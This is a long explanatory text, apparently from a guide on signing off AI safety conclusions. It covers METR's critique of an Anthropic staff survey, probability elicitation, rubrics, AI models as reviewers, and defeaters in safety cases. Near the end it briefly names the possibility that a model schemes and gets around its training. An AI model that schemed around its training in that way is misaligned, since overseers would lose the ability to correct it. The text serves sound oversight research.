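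The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 respondents "believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low because the model's capabilities were limited.

METR obtained the questions, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was one in a thousand had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. METR concluded that these answers were compatible with any level of risk from 0% to 50%, so they could not support calling the risk "very low".

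Rounding an estimate to the middle of its box can lose a lot of information. If an employee correctly believed the chance was 1%, a reader who took the middle of the box would put it at 25%, and the expected Brier score would rise from about 0.01 to nearly 0.07.

The unanimous result was also less solid than it looked. Five of the 16 had first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them directly and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. Its staff had no reason to think anyone had applied strong pressure, but warned that people may find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form.

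Following up with only those five skews the results even if nobody feels pressured. Some of the other 11 may have misread the question too, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold than the real one. Nobody asked them, so any errors that made the model look safe stayed in the results, while errors that made it look dangerous could be corrected. Anthropic could have avoided this by questioning all 16, or equal numbers from each side, and publishing the counts from before and after.

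One of the five never directly said the chance was below 50%. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. In its original review, METR objected to this as a miscount. Its staff wrote that it would be more accurate to say that one participant did not directly answer and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. METR dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

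The form's wording may have influenced the answers. Its title mentioned "ASL 4", Anthropic's name for the stricter level of protection, and its opening sentence described the survey as a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording could lead employees to understate what the model could do. It also considered 16 answers a small number. Even if the 16 had been a random sample and nobody had dissented, the calculation used for the 300 clean trials shows that as many as 17% of all staff could have disagreed.

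Another survey question asked employees for a numerical estimate of how much the model raised their productivity, and their answers ranged from 30% to 700%. That range shows either serious disagreement or very different kinds of work. The question about replacing a researcher may have hidden just as much disagreement, since everyone who put the probability below 50% gave the same answer.

METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people enter any percentage. It also asked for more respondents, neutral wording, and a better description of how long each person had used the model. METR still accepted the "very low" rating, based on its own tests and the model's months in public use.

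### An instrument finer than the claim

A survey can't support a claim that a risk is "very low" if its answer options are too coarse, however many reviewers respond. If "very low" means under 1%, at least one possible answer must lie entirely below 1%.

The survey was about a capability, while Anthropic's claim was about a catastrophe, which requires both the capability and a disaster that follows from it. Anthropic based its low rating on the limits of the model. It called disaster "at least plausible" once AI can automate nearly all research and gave no probability for it, so the rating had to depend mostly on the survey. A low probability of disaster could also have supported the rating. If there is a 45% chance that the model has the capability, but only a 1% chance that the capability would lead to disaster, the overall risk is 0.45%, which many people would call very low.

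A finer probability scale doesn't help if reviewers use it to estimate the wrong outcome. METR noted that AI could speed up research dramatically without fully replacing researchers, for example if it did all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction. An employee could correctly put the chance of full replacement below 1% even if the model were dangerous because it sped up research this much.

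For its own survey, Larkfield could offer six answers: below 0.1%, 0.1–1%, 1–5%, 5–20%, 20–50%, and above 50%. The narrow bands at the bottom match the claims the panel wants to make and give earlier warning. If the typical answer rose from 0.5% to 3% and then to 15% over three models, Larkfield would see the trend, whereas respondents using Anthropic's February form would have given the same answer each time. By August, according to Mowshowitz, a substantial number of Anthropic's engineers were saying that models might fully replace junior employees within several months.

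Adding finer options to the form doesn't make people's judgment finer, though. If Larkfield's researchers can't tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance, their choice between the two lowest boxes will be a guess. The form's scale limits the survey's precision, and the respondents' skill may limit it further.

### Eliciting and checking probabilities

Researchers in other fields have developed structured elicitation methods to get better estimates from experts. Typically, organizers define the event so that everyone is judging the same thing, and each expert privately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. The experts then see each other's answers without names, discuss the differences, and privately revise their own. Private answers make it harder for a senior person to sway the rest, and the discussion reveals misunderstandings. Anthropic also used follow-up messages to look for misunderstandings,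 but only among people with alarming answers.

Organizers must also decide how to combine the estimates, and the choice matters a great deal at low probabilities. If five reviewers put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 20%, the median is 0.5% but the mean is about 4.3%. The mean depends almost entirely on the 20% estimate, while the median would be the same even if that reviewer had said 90%. Larkfield should choose the method before it sees the answers, publish the whole range, and find out why one reviewer said 20%. That reviewer may have misread the question or may know something the others don't.

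Experts also differ in skill. The mathematician Roger Cooke's method tests them on questions whose answers the organizers already know, and gives more weight to experts who do well. Colson and Cooke (2017) compared this method with simple averaging in 33 studies, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check the results. Cooke's weighting did better in 26 of them on a measure that rewards both accuracy and narrow ranges. On accuracy alone, simple averaging did somewhat better, so the advantage came from narrower ranges.

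Such tests partly measure calibration. A reviewer is well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, events they give a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time, and so on. METR doubted that Anthropic's staff were calibrated on this subject, partly because of METR's own experiments. In its 2025 trial, 16 experienced software developers expected AI tools to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards they thought the tools had cut it by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with the tools.

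Those developers overrated the AI, and a survey with the same error would exaggerate the danger. METR's main concern about the Anthropic survey was that it might understate the danger. Its staff especially doubted that people who had spent little time with a model could judge the most it might do with better tools. Since the two errors are in opposite directions, Larkfield can't simply adjust every answer up or down.

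Checking calibration at low probabilities also takes many forecasts. Suppose a reviewer gives a 1% chance to each of 59 unrelated events and none of them happens. That is just enough to rule out, at 95% confidence, that such events happen 5% of the time. Nobody can run this check on catastrophes, but Larkfield could run it on questions that resolve within weeks, such as whether the model will complete a particular week-long project without help, or whether outside testers will defeat a particular safeguard. Good results would justify more trust in the reviewers' judgment of the model than in their estimate of what would follow if a safeguard failed.

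### The charge of false precision

Kent's "poets", who preferred words to numbers, still have a reasonable argument. A panel that writes "0.7%" may seem to have measured something when its members have only compared their impressions. Executives may then approve the model because 0.7% is below a 1% limit, even though the panel could as easily have written 2%. A reviewer who knows the limit can also settle on 0.9%, much as a manager can keep an accounting misstatement just below the size that triggers an investigation.

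A probability estimate need not be exact. A panel can acknowledge more uncertainty by writing "between 0.1% and 2%" than by writing "very low", and the range still rules out 10%. Replacing the range with a word hides how uncertain the panel is without making it any less uncertain. Others can also score how wrong a numerical estimate turned out to be, and over many forecasts the scores show whose judgment deserves trust. They can't score "very low", because its author can always say afterwards that it meant something else.

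For events with a probability of several percent or more, Friedman and colleagues' results favor the reply. The objection is stronger for rare catastrophes, because there is little evidence that people can estimate such small chances, and a second decimal place would add no information. Cutoffs a factor of ten apart are a reasonable compromise. Larkfield could define "very low" as below 0.1% over the next year and "low" as 0.1% to 1%, and print those ranges beside the words.

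A definition like that would also expose weak evidence. If the panel wrote "very low (below 0.1%)" and cited as evidence a survey whose lowest answer was "below 50%", readers would notice the gap. The panel would have to find better evidence, choose a higher rating, or explain why its members believed the risk was so much lower than the survey could show.

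## Scoring rubrics

A panel that finds weak evidence in a file has to decide how much the weakness matters. One reviewer may let strong test results make up for a poor survey, while another may refuse to sign because of the survey alone. A developer can settle this before the review by writing a rubric, a scoring guide that names the dimensions to judge and describes each level of each one.

### Building a rubric

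Larkfield's panel has to decide whether a file supports the sentence "This model could not double the pace of AI progress." The company first chooses five dimensions, which are the qualities such a file needs: how hard the staff tried to bring out the model's best performance, whether the evidence could have revealed that the model had this ability, whether the evidence is free of the model's influence, whether the file explains results that point the other way, and whether the records are clear. A file should be able to do well on one dimension and badly on another, because if two dimensions overlap, the panel will count the same flaw twice.

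Larkfield then describes four levels for each dimension. Labels such as "poor" and "good" would be as vague as "low risk", so each level also needs an anchor, a described example that fixes what the level means. This is the scale for the second dimension, the ability to reveal a crossing:

| Level | Description | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The results would probably look the same if the model were past the threshold | The previous model already scored above 95% on every test, and the survey asks only whether researchers find the model useful |
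| 2 | At least one result would look different, but only for a model well past the threshold | The estimated rate of progress has an interval as wide as 1.3 to 3 |
| 3 | At least one result would look different for a model just past the threshold | The estimate has an interval no wider than 1.3 to 1.7 |
| 4 | Results from two independent sources would look different, and the staff have checked this | As for level 3, and outside testers also graded month-long research projects; both measures picked out an earlier period when progress sped up |

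The score depends on the quality of the evidence, not on the result. For example, a file with a narrow interval around 2.6 would score at least 3 even though its model is past the threshold. The panel would still escalate because of the result.

Each panel member then scores the file alone and in writing, one dimension at a time, and quotes the passage that justifies each score. If a file falls between two levels, the member gives the lower one. Scoring alone keeps members from swaying one another, as with private probability estimates. They score one dimension at a time because a reader who admires the testing tends to be generous about everything else. The members then compare scores, discuss the differences and revise, and Larkfield keeps both the original and revised scores.

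### Turning scores into a decision

Suppose the panel settles on these scores:

| Dimension | Score |
|---|---|
| Effort to bring out the model's best performance | 4 |
| Ability to reveal a crossing | 1 |
| Freedom from the model's influence | 4 |
| Treatment of contrary results | 3 |
| Clarity of the records | 4 |

The file's scores average 3.2, so it passes if Larkfield approves any file that averages at least 3, but fails if a score of 1 on any dimension blocks approval.

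The second rule is the right one here because the first three dimensions are each necessary for the conclusion, so a 1 on any of them should block approval. If the results would look the same for a dangerous model, it doesn't matter how carefully the staff collected them or how clearly they wrote them up. Averaging makes sense only when one quality can substitute for another, as when several partial tests cover each other's gaps. A file that is merely unclear can go back for rewriting.

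A blocking rule has a price, because every added dimension is another chance to stop a sound file by mistake. Suppose a scorer wrongly gives a 1 on 5% of sound dimensions and correctly gives a 1 to 80% of real critical flaws. With three blocking dimensions, and scorers who make independent mistakes, the results are:

| Who can block | Sound files blocked | Critical flaws caught |
|---|---|---|
| A single scorer | 14% | 80% |
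| Either of two scorers | 26% | 96% |
| Two scorers, only if they agree | 1% | 64% |

Only the middle rule catches at least 90% of critical flaws. It also blocks about a quarter of the files that are sound, though the panel can clear some of these in discussion if the scorer who gave the 1 withdraws it and records why. With ten blocking dimensions, the same rule would block 64% of sound files, and people would soon look for ways around it.

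### METR's grid

METR used a small rubric in its May 2026 review of Anthropic's argument that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. It rated five claims on up to three dimensions each. "Adequacy of information" covers whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly or left gaps it could easily have filled. "Analytical rigor" covers whether the reasoning supports the claim. "Agreement" covers whether METR believes the claim, based on evidence from the report or anywhere else.

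METR also graded each issue by its effect on the report's main conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion. A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but doesn't overturn the conclusion. A critical issue is likely to make METR reject the conclusion. The worst issue determines the rating for rigor or adequacy, so strengths elsewhere can't offset it.

| Claim (shortened) | Analytical rigor | Adequacy of information | Agreement |
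|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | significant issues | sufficient | agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | significant issues | not applicable | uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | significant issues | sufficient | agree |
| The same would hold if all developers had similar models and practices | sufficient | not applicable | agree |
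| If Anthropic becomes less sure of the model's limits, its reports must become more comprehensive | sufficient | not applicable | agree |

The second row is the most informative because it shows which step was weak, and a single overall grade would have hidden that. METR accepted the claim about the model and the claim about the risk, but wasn't sure that the first was enough to support the second. One reason was that Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for every other field without arguing that AI research would be automated first.

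METR split its verdict in the same way. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. Its agreement depended on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

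Auditors make the same distinction. Under the PCAOB's standard, a company can have a material weakness in its controls even if its accounts contain no material misstatement, because the weakness could allow one in the future. Similarly, Anthropic's conclusion could be correct even if the review behind it would have missed a dangerous model. A developer also can't rely on outside evidence to compensate for a weak review, because nobody has months of public experience with a model when the developer must decide whether to release it.

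METR's severity grades are less useful to an auditor than its split verdict, because they depend partly on what METR already knew. METR graded no issue "critical", but wrote that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information and might have called some issues critical. The same gap in a report can therefore be significant or critical depending on what the reviewer already knows. A better grid would have two severity columns, one based on the report alone for an auditor testing the review, and one based on all the evidence for an executive deciding about the model.

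In its original review, METR also graded the miscounted survey answer as a significant issue with adequacy of information. The updated version omits this issue, but METR recommends that readers refer to the original, which covers the report as METR received it. That is a good reason for Larkfield to keep its first set of scores too, because otherwise a file that needed three rounds of repairs will look like one that was sound from the start.

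### Evidence from other fields

Forensic psychologists face a similar problem when they judge whether a patient is likely to become violent. Many use the HCR-20, which lists 20 risk factors: ten from the patient's history, five about present mental state and five about future circumstances. The assessor rates each factor and then judges the overall risk low, moderate or high, without having to add up the ratings. Psychologists call this approach structured professional judgment.

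Douglas, Ogloff and Hart (2003), in *Evaluation of a Model of Violence Risk Assessment Among Forensic Psychiatric Patients*, studied 100 patients released into the community. Pairs of assessors agreed on the final judgment with a weighted kappa of 0.61, a statistic that counts confusing low with high as a larger disagreement than confusing low with moderate. That is respectable agreement, but no group worked without the guide, so the study doesn't show how much the guide contributed.

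*A Comparative Study of Violence Risk Assessment Tools* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2011) reviewed 68 studies of nine tools. The HCR-20 typically had an area under the curve of about 0.70, which means that, given one person who later became violent and one who didn't, it ranked the violent one higher about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders* (Hanson and Morton-Bourgon, 2009) compared how far apart different methods placed people who reoffended sexually and people who didn't. The gap was 0.42 standard deviations for unstructured judgment, 0.46 for structured professional judgment, and 0.67 for statistical formulas. Most of the improvement therefore came from the formulas, which researchers had fitted to large numbers of known outcomes. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes and near misses, so they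 can't fit such a formula.

Schools and universities have used rubrics much longer than AI developers have. In *The Use of Scoring Rubrics* (2007), Jonsson and Svingby reviewed 75 studies. Two scorers usually gave exactly the same score 55–75% of the time. They were within one level of each other about 90% of the time, though two people scoring at random on a four-level scale would be that close 62.5% of the time. Under Larkfield's rule, a one-level difference can also determine whether a file is blocked or approved.

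Jonsson and Svingby concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if scorers rate each dimension separately, the rubric is specific to the task, and scorers have examples or training. But they found that a rubric doesn't by itself make the judgments valid, since scorers can agree closely and still be measuring the wrong thing.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) adapted the idea for executives in *Noise*. In their mediating assessments protocol, a group divides a decision into several assessments, keeps them as independent as possible and compares each with similar past cases. At the decision meeting, members score each assessment privately, discuss it and score again. They consider the overall decision only after finishing all the assessments, and they may then use intuition instead of a formula.

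Most of the evidence for the protocol comes from research on its parts, especially research on job interviews. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett et al., 2022) estimated that ratings from structured interviews correlate at 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured interviews. The difference is large, but interviewers assess candidates for familiar jobs, and employers eventually learn how well the people they hire perform.

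Researchers disagree about whether to allow intuition after scoring. Conway, Jako and Goodman (1995), in a meta-analysis of the reliability of selection interviews, found that separate ratings helped when a formula combined them, but found no evidence that they helped when interviewers combined them by judgment. Douglas and colleagues, however, found that assessors' final judgments predicted violence better than the HCR-20's numbers alone. Larkfield can limit the damage from bad intuition by letting the panel escalate a file with good scores but not approve one that the scores have blocked.

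### How often safety experts agree

The most direct evidence from AI safety comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested whether AI models can tell which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. To measure those preferences, ten experienced researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. The rubric defined a 1 as a typical idea from a language model, a 3 as an idea at the level of a research trainee, and a 5 as an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. The researchers scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

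Baig and colleagues then checked how often each researcher's preferences matched those of the two researchers in the other pair. These are the results for proposals that answered the same question, leaving out ties:

| Preferences | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
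| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Across all their judgments, experts with a shared, anchored rubric agreed about as often as expected by chance (50%). Discussion alone didn't help. Agreement rose only among researchers who reported strong confidence, and it rose further when they saw a wide gap between the proposals. The last row covers fewer than 20 comparisons.

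The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, chosen because one researcher was confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores matched that researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time. A more direct comparison, possible for only 50 of the pairs, gave 83%. Both figures are for clear cases, but a safety panel also has to decide unclear ones.

If each pair has a right answer, and all experts are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, then experts who agree with each other 77% of the time are each right about 87% of the time. Experts who agree 53% of the time are each right about 62% of the time. A majority of nine such experts would be right only about 77% of the time, and less often if they shared a misconception.

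These results may understate how much reviewers would agree on a sign-off. The researchers had about six minutes to score each proposal alone and four more to discuss it, and some of the proposals were outside their specialties. Choosing the more promising of two proposals is also a different task from deciding whether a file supports a conclusion. Everyone used the rubric, so the study can't show whether they would have agreed even less without it.

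Recordings of the discussions show which disagreements a better rubric could reduce. About 21% arose because researchers gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. The rubric suggested averaging the scores for the research question and the approach, but it let researchers favor whichever mattered more in the field. A fixed rule would have removed some of that disagreement. Another 17% arose because somebody had misread the proposal, which a second reader can catch. The largest share, 23%, came from different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. A rubric can't settle those disagreements, but it can require reviewers to write down the expectation behind a score so that somebody can test it.

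### AI models as reviewers

Claude Fable 5, the best of the 19 AI models in the original test, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. With so few pairs, the uncertainty is roughly plus or minus ten percentage points, so this result is only narrowly above chance. Every other model was statistically indistinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

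*TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on a related skill, judgment about experiments. A model that did well at this might still be poor at judging whether a safety argument is convincing. For now, Larkfield shouldn't count an AI model as one of the two independent scorers on its blocking dimensions.

A model given a rubric may not follow it. The TASTE rubric told both reviewers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. But when both proposals in a pair answered the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications relied mainly on that question. Accuracy on those pairs rose by 17 percentage points when Baig and colleagues hid the question. Swapping the order of two proposals also shifted the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. An auditor can run both checks on any AI reviewer by removing material that the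 rubric excludes and reversing the order of the files.

A model's strictness can also depend on its instructions. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, judged research proposals. With a standard prompt, it flagged 5.4% of the weak proposals and none of the strong ones. A more aggressive prompt raised those rates to 55.6% and about 26%. A developer that reports only the share of weak files its AI reviewer caught could raise that figure by rewording the prompt.

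### The charge that rubrics reward what is easy to score

Two scorers can readily agree on how many tests a file contains, but they may never agree on whether those were the right tests. A company can therefore raise agreement by no longer asking scorers whether the tests were right. The TASTE benchmark reached 77% agreement partly by leaving out close calls. That is reasonable for comparing models, which requires a reliable answer key, but a safety panel can't skip its hard files. Staff who know the rubric can also write their files to match the description of level 4.

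The objection is correct about how rubrics go wrong, and Jonsson and Svingby's finding on validity supports it. But an unstructured review has the same difficulty with hard questions and leaves less of a record. If Larkfield's members disagree about whether the evidence could have revealed a crossing, a rubric at least records the disagreement.

Larkfield should choose dimensions by whether a failure on them would undermine the conclusion, and keep them even if reviewers' agreement on them is poor. It should publish agreement separately for each dimension, so that near-perfect agreement on clarity can't hide poor agreement on the others. It should also add one open question: "Is there a reason to refuse approval that the rubric does not cover?" Any member who answers yes can escalate.

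Larkfield also needs a rule for wide splits in scores. If one member gives the evidence a 1 and another gives it a 4, the average of 2.5 reflects neither member's opinion. One of them has probably misread the file or knows something the other doesn't, and the panel should find out which before anyone signs.

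## Required counter-arguments

One open question in Larkfield's rubric is whether there is a reason to refuse approval that the rubric does not cover. A reviewer can answer "no" without having looked for one. To prevent this, Larkfield could require each reviewer to write down, before signing, the strongest counter-arguments to the conclusion, what evidence would show that each one holds, and what in the file rebuts it.

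### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft of a type in service since 1969, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in midair. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had most likely reached a pipe carrying very hot air. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had prepared a safety case for the fleet between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave found that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

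The people who worked on the Nimrod's safety case assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated their task as documenting what they already believed. But 30 years without a fuel fire showed only that such fires were rare. Someone required to argue that the aircraft was unsafe would have had a reason to ask where fuel could meet a source of heat.

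BAE Systems handed over its work with more than 40% of the hazards still open, and the project went ahead, so writing doubts down wasn't enough. Having a separate reviewer wasn't enough either, because the independent adviser, QinetiQ, supported the sign-off without having read BAE's reports. Larkfield therefore needs a rule that an unanswered counter-argument blocks approval, and evidence that whoever answered it had read the file.

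### Reviewers who argue against themselves

The simplest form of the requirement is for reviewers to consider the opposite of what they believe. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this in two experiments with 150 participants. In one, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies with opposite findings on whether it deters murder. Some participants had to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if its result had been reversed. They showed less bias than participants told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, gave a similar result. A sign-off form that only tells reviewers to be objective therefore probably does little to reduce bias.

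Listing counter-arguments can help experts too. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked car experts to value a used car after hearing someone else's figure. The figure influenced the experts' valuations less if they first listed arguments against it. A safety panel that reads "estimated speed-up: 1.4" before making its own estimate is in much the same position.

Evidence from auditing suggests that staff who write a long justification of a safety conclusion may persuade themselves as they write, which is a further reason to require counter-arguments. In *Explanation and Counterexplanation during Audit Analytical Review*, Koonce (1992) gave auditors an unexpected change in a client's figures and a possible cause. Auditors who wrote why that cause could be right became more confident in it. Those who then also wrote why it could be wrong were less confident than those who wrote only the supporting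 explanation.

The effects of considering the opposite can be small. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, participants who had seen a high starting score for a supplier put their chance of using it again at 74%, compared with 68% for those who also considered the opposite. The difference is about 0.3 standard deviations and is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test. Ratings of the supplier's service hardly changed.

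None of these results shows that considering the opposite makes reviewers better at telling good conclusions from bad ones. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes a less favorable explanation, that people who think of an opposing possibility split the difference and give a more moderate answer. A safety panel that did this would become more suspicious of every file, so it would catch more crossings only by also escalating more harmless models. To find out whether the requirement improves its reviews, a developer has to measure both the share of crossings the panel catches and the share of harmless models it escalates.

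### How many reasons to ask for

Asking for more reasons can make people's judgments worse. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002), participants read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, learned who had won, and then listed either two or ten ways the war could have ended differently. Those asked for ten found the task hard and came away thinking the actual outcome was more inevitable, apparently because they took the difficulty as a sign that there were few good alternatives. Similarly, Kadous, Krische and Sedor (2006) found that financial analysts made less optimistic forecasts after writing a few reasons why a company's plans might fail, but not after having to write many.

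A form with ten blank lines could therefore leave a reviewer more confident in a bad conclusion. Larkfield should ask each member for the two or three strongest counter-arguments and combine the answers into a longer list. It can also supply some itself. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* compared people who had to write at least three arguments against a belief with people who received three ready-made ones and then looked for others. Supplied arguments helped people give up conclusions they had drawn from an invented study. In a safety review, though, whoever supplies the arguments also chooses which ones to leave out.

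### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

A developer can instead assign one person to argue against approval. Schwenk (1990) combined the results of experiments, mostly in laboratories, on this kind of devil's advocacy. People who received an expert's recommendation and a critique of it generally made better decisions than people who received only the recommendation. Results were less consistent for dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions.

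A devil's advocate is only playing a role, and colleagues know it. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared three versions of the role with a group member who really disagreed. The real dissenter prompted more and better ideas than any of the three. In a related experiment the same year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate led people to think of further arguments for what they already believed. A panel can hear its advocate, feel thorough, and approve with more confidence than before.

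Someone at Larkfield who already doubts the conclusion should write the case against it. If nobody does, assigning someone to argue against it is a reasonable substitute. The assigned person should have access to the raw results and time to run a test, because a new result is harder to dismiss as part of the role than an argument is.

### Separate challenge teams

Barrett and colleagues prefer to have different people argue the two sides. They point out that developers who write a safety case are trying to reach a particular conclusion, which makes them prone to motivated reasoning. For example, they may test a model's hacking ability on a task so hard that a dangerous model would fail it too. Barrett and colleagues compare the developers to defense lawyers, whose bias does little harm as long as a prosecutor argues the other side.

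Barrett and colleagues propose that the people who write a safety case first attack it themselves, partly by imagining that it has failed and asking why. Coworkers who had no part in writing it then look for further flaws, followed by outsiders. The writers repair the safety case after each round. In support, Barrett and colleagues cite a missile defense system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. One case can't show how often outsiders find what insiders missed, but it does show that what insiders miss can be serious.

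The court analogy is also imperfect. Opposing biases cancel out only if the two sides are about equally strong, but a developer's staff usually have months with the model, while an outside challenger may have days. A trial judge also has no stake in the verdict, whereas the executives who decide whether to release a model have a stake in the outcome.

### Comparing several explanations at once

Intelligence analysts have a more elaborate method, the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists several explanations and marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each of them. The best explanation is the one with the least evidence against it, which isn't always the one with the most in its favor.

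Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the analysis of competing hypotheses or not, on a task with a known probabilistic answer. Analysts trained in the method skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate. The sample was small and the task artificial, but the participants were professionals using a technique designed for their work. A developer should therefore not assume that a more elaborate review form will produce a better review.

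### How to handle a defeater

A counter-argument is easy to lose in a long file. Safety engineers deal with this by attaching each one to the exact part of the argument it attacks. They call it a defeater, a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, distinguish three types:

| Type | What it attacks | Example from Larkfield |
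|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | the claim itself | In one research area, progress has already doubled |
| Undermining | the evidence | Staff ran the tests on an earlier version of the model |
| Undercutting | the step from evidence to claim | The results are correct, but the tests cover only engineering |

Undercutting defeaters are the easiest to overlook, because every fact in the file can be true.

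*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains how to handle a defeater in the method that Barrett and colleagues used. A reviewer can start by attaching a vague doubt, such as "I think there's something missing here", to a claim. That claim and every claim that depends on it, up to the conclusion, count as unsupported, so nobody may treat the safety case as complete. Somebody then has to investigate the doubt, make it specific and build a small argument for or against it.

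If the defeater turns out to be right, it is sustained, and the authors have to change the safety case or the system itself. A refuted defeater stays in the file as a comment, so that a later reviewer with the same worry can find the answer. Refuting a defeater requires new evidence or showing a flaw in its reasoning. Answering "the survey is unreliable" with "the survey is reliable" only repeats the original claim.

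The authors may also leave a defeater unresolved and accept it as a residual doubt. They must then explain in writing why the risk is tolerable, considering both how likely the doubt is to be right and how much harm would follow if it were. Residual doubts can add up. One doubt with a 1% chance of overturning the conclusion may be tolerable, but twenty such doubts could together have a nearly 20% chance of overturning it.

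A sustained defeater leaves a claim unsupported but does not show that it is false. If Larkfield's staff tested the wrong version of the model, the panel has learned nothing about whether the right version is past the threshold. The panel then decides the case by applying the default rule.

Some engineers go further and build the whole argument from defeaters. In this method, called eliminative argumentation, they start from the opposite of what they hope to show, such as "the system is unsafe", list every reason it could be true, and refute each one. This protects against the Nimrod mistake because they start by assuming danger. However, the argument depends on the list being complete, and a danger that nobody thought of will be missing from it, just as it would be from an ordinary safety case.

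Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater should raise confidence or merely restore it. The answer depends on what the reviewer believed beforehand. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure of a conclusion and sees a 4% chance that the survey misled everyone and a 6% chance of some other error. Ruling out the survey problem should raise the reviewer's confidence to 90 ÷ 96, or about 94%. If the reviewer had never considered the survey problem, the original 90% was too high, and ruling it out may only justify that figure.

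### When the search may stop

Goodenough and colleagues illustrate the search with a medical device's keypad, whose markings must be unambiguous. They find six specific reasons for doubt. For example, the experts may have reviewed an outdated design, or the people in the user trials may not have been typical. Their evidence eliminates four of the six, and they write the result as 4|6, read as "four out of six".

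A count of 4|6 doesn't mean there is a two-thirds probability that the markings are clear, because one of the two remaining doubts could be fatal, or both could be trivial. An author can also improve the count without learning anything, since adding forty feeble objections and refuting them all moves it from 4|6 to 44|46. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording a severity and a rationale for each defeater, especially when someone dismisses it. Goodenough and colleagues are more interested in the remaining doubts than in the total.

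Reviewers stop refining a doubt when no further objection to the answer seems credible. This is sensible, but it makes the decision depend on which objections the reviewers can think of. The people who prepared the Nimrod safety case would have stopped almost immediately.

A developer can get a rough check by having two challengers search separately and comparing their lists. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times:

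estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ number on both lists

Suppose one challenger finds 12 serious objections to Larkfield's file and the other finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The estimated total is 20, and together they have found 16, so about 4 remain. If only 2 had been on both lists, the estimate would be 60 and they would have found only 20, so the search should continue. The estimate assumes that the challengers work independently and that all objections are equally easy to find. Two people with the same training tend to find the same obvious flaws, which makes the search look more complete than it is. Low overlap is therefore a good reason to continue, but high overlap is only weak evidence that it is safe to stop.

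Reviewers have limited time, so the order in which they examine counter-arguments, or defeaters, also matters. Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with defeaters that are likely to hold, would do the most damage and take little effort to resolve. To estimate how likely defeaters were to hold, they used 50 copies of a small OpenAI model to stand in for a panel of experts and asked about eight defeaters to a safety case on cyberattacks. Seven estimates were between 62% and 73%, too close together to help much with ranking. The eighth, for the possibility that a model schemes and gets around its training, was 19%. Repeated runs gave nearly the same figures, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is little evidence that the figures are right.

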